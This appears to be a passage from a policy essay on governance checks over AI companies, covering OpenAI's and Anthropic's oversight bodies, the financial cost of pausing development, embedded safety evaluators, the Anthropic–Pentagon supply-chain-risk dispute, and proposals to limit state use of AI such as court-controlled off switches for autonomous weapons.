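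OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions about safety. Formally, this is more power than Anthropic's trust has. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often have to overrule their own decisions. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board. Fried also thinks OpenAI might ask state attorneys general to relax the terms of the restructuring if those terms made it hard to sell shares.

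OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the company can stop a launch, but not that the foundation's committee has ever used its veto.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) compare these bodies with the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, and in 2022 it gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which is what the directors had tried to prevent. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors also achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

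Speaking before Anthropic's share offering, Fried preferred the company's design to OpenAI's because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid going too far. But the investors' power also makes the trust weakest when the stakes are highest, because investors who might tolerate a delay of a few weeks would have much more reason to abolish the trust if it tried to stop the company's most valuable product.

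### Why a pause is hard to afford

Directors of an ordinary company are expected to serve its shareholders. In a public benefit corporation, they must also weigh the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. The board can therefore give up some profit for safety, but it doesn't have to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors strike this balance. Someone harmed by the reckless release of an AI system would have to rely on other laws.

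Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the company also tells them it won't pace development alone, and that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI. The article also lists criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who points out that Anthropic's latest safety policy dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks.

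Contracts for computing make stopping more expensive. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. If those payments fall evenly over the year, about $17 billion would come due during a 90-day pause. Anthropic could pay this because it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering and could keep selling its existing models. But its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so meeting the full commitment probably depends on further growth, and therefore on new models.

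Fixed costs also magnify the effect of lost sales. Suppose a company has revenue of $60 billion and costs of $50 billion, and a pause cuts its revenue by a third. If its costs also fell by a third, it would still make a profit of nearly $7 billion. If contracts kept its costs at $50 billion, it would lose $10 billion.

An opinion article in Common Dreams cites a report that about 80% of the computing commitments in an earlier draft of Anthropic's prospectus were non-cancellable. It calls for licences that would let a regulator pause training regardless of such contracts. It warns that once pension funds and index funds hold AI shares, tens of millions of American households will have a financial reason to oppose a slowdown. These investors can't outvote Anthropic's founders, but they can sell their shares or lobby Congress. A falling share price would make it harder for the company to raise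 money and keep staff.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed "embedded evaluators" with employee-like access, who would check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz reports that the companies are letting evaluators in but haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

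When METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face attack, they accepted restrictions that ruled out some of the most obvious questions. An OpenAI employee who came across something suspicious from outside the agreed dates could ask a colleague about it, but these researchers had agreed in advance not to.

Evaluators can't overrule anyone, so their influence depends on what they can publish and who acts on it. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's August risk report, which is some evidence that METR is independent.

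Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the writer Kevin Bass's claim that METR's funding can be traced to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos hasn't verified the claim. Moskovitz says he doesn't benefit personally from the shares, and METR says it refuses money from AI companies. If Bass is right about the funding, METR may have a conflict of interest, but that wouldn't show that it changed its findings.

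### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted assurances that the US government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). Officials normally use this designation to exclude suppliers whose products an adversary could sabotage or use for spying.

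The government made two parallel designations under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other, which the August ruling had not removed because the laws were different. The majority in the two-to-one decision accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

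There is a good democratic argument for the government's position. Voters choose the president who commands the armed forces. If a supplier of essential technology such as Anthropic could decide which lawful operations to support, a few unelected executives would have a veto over part of national defence. A company that can alter its model might also change how the model behaves during a war. People who worry about unchecked power in AI companies have reason to take this argument seriously.

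On the other side, companies can normally refuse terms they dislike, and customers can choose another supplier. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude from Anthropic without designating the company a security risk. The designation also threatens Anthropic's business with defence contractors, and it may discourage other developers from setting limits. The security argument applies equally to any developer that can update the models it supplies, so using it only against the company that objected would look more like punishment than caution.

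Even if Anthropic wins, its refusal will restrict only the use of Claude. Suppose five companies could supply a suitable model, and each independently had a 50% chance of refusing to let the military use it for surveillance. The chance that all five would refuse is only about 3%. Competition protects customers from depending on one developer, but it also helps a government find another supplier when one refuses.

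The dispute also shows a risk of giving officials the power to block dangerous models. The Common Dreams article supports licensing, but says that no administration should be able to use it to extract favours such as unrestricted military access to AI.

### Limits on the state's own use of AI

Congress could legislate the limits that Anthropic sought by agreement, which would answer the objection that nobody elected the company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes requiring autonomous weapons, and any systems that direct them, to respond to courts, legislation and senior human commanders. A court or legal review panel might control an off switch. He would also ban the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans, including use by the police.

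An off switch for the weapons could partly replace the protection that comes from soldiers refusing illegal orders. But the army would maintain the weapons, so it might be able to disable the switch. A coup could also be over before a court had heard the case. Amodei also suggests training the weapons to respond to legitimate authority. That could work faster, but people would have to trust whoever trained the weapons.

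Another proposal would limit the data that the government can buy. American investigators generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over someone's location history, but they can buy similar information from data brokers. AI makes such data much more useful. If a person spent an hour studying each of 260 million adults' records, the job would take 130,000 people working full-time for a year. If AI could do it for 10 cents per adult, the total cost would be $26 million. Closing this loophole would make mass surveillance harder, but agencies would still have the records they collect themselves.

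Amodei also wants anyone facing regulatory or legal action to have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in the case. Otherwise an agency could find weaknesses in a person's defence that their lawyer couldn't have anticipated. Access to the same model wouldn't make the two sides equal, though, if the agency could spend $100,000 on computing and the defendant only $100. Such a right would need public funding, as the right to a defence lawyer does for people who can't afford one.

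### What a handful of cases can show

Gioino counts only three companies that have given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. In two of them, Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, the guardians' most important decision was reversed. Three cases are too few to estimate reliably how often such bodies fail. Even if they were a random sample, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%, at 95% confidence. The record also leaves out quiet successes, because managers who drop a risky plan to avoid a veto have little reason to announce it.

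The cases are more useful for showing how formal authority can fail. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but couldn't replace the staff, and Ben & Jerry's directors had no lasting way to stop the company's owner. Anthropic can refuse to supply a model, but the government can use another one and penalise Anthropic for refusing.

The California court is the clearest example here of a check working against a more powerful party. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon could dismiss the judge, and the court didn't depend on either for money or information. Anthropic's trustees and embedded evaluators are less independent. The founders and employees can overrule the trustees, and the evaluators can see only what the company allows.
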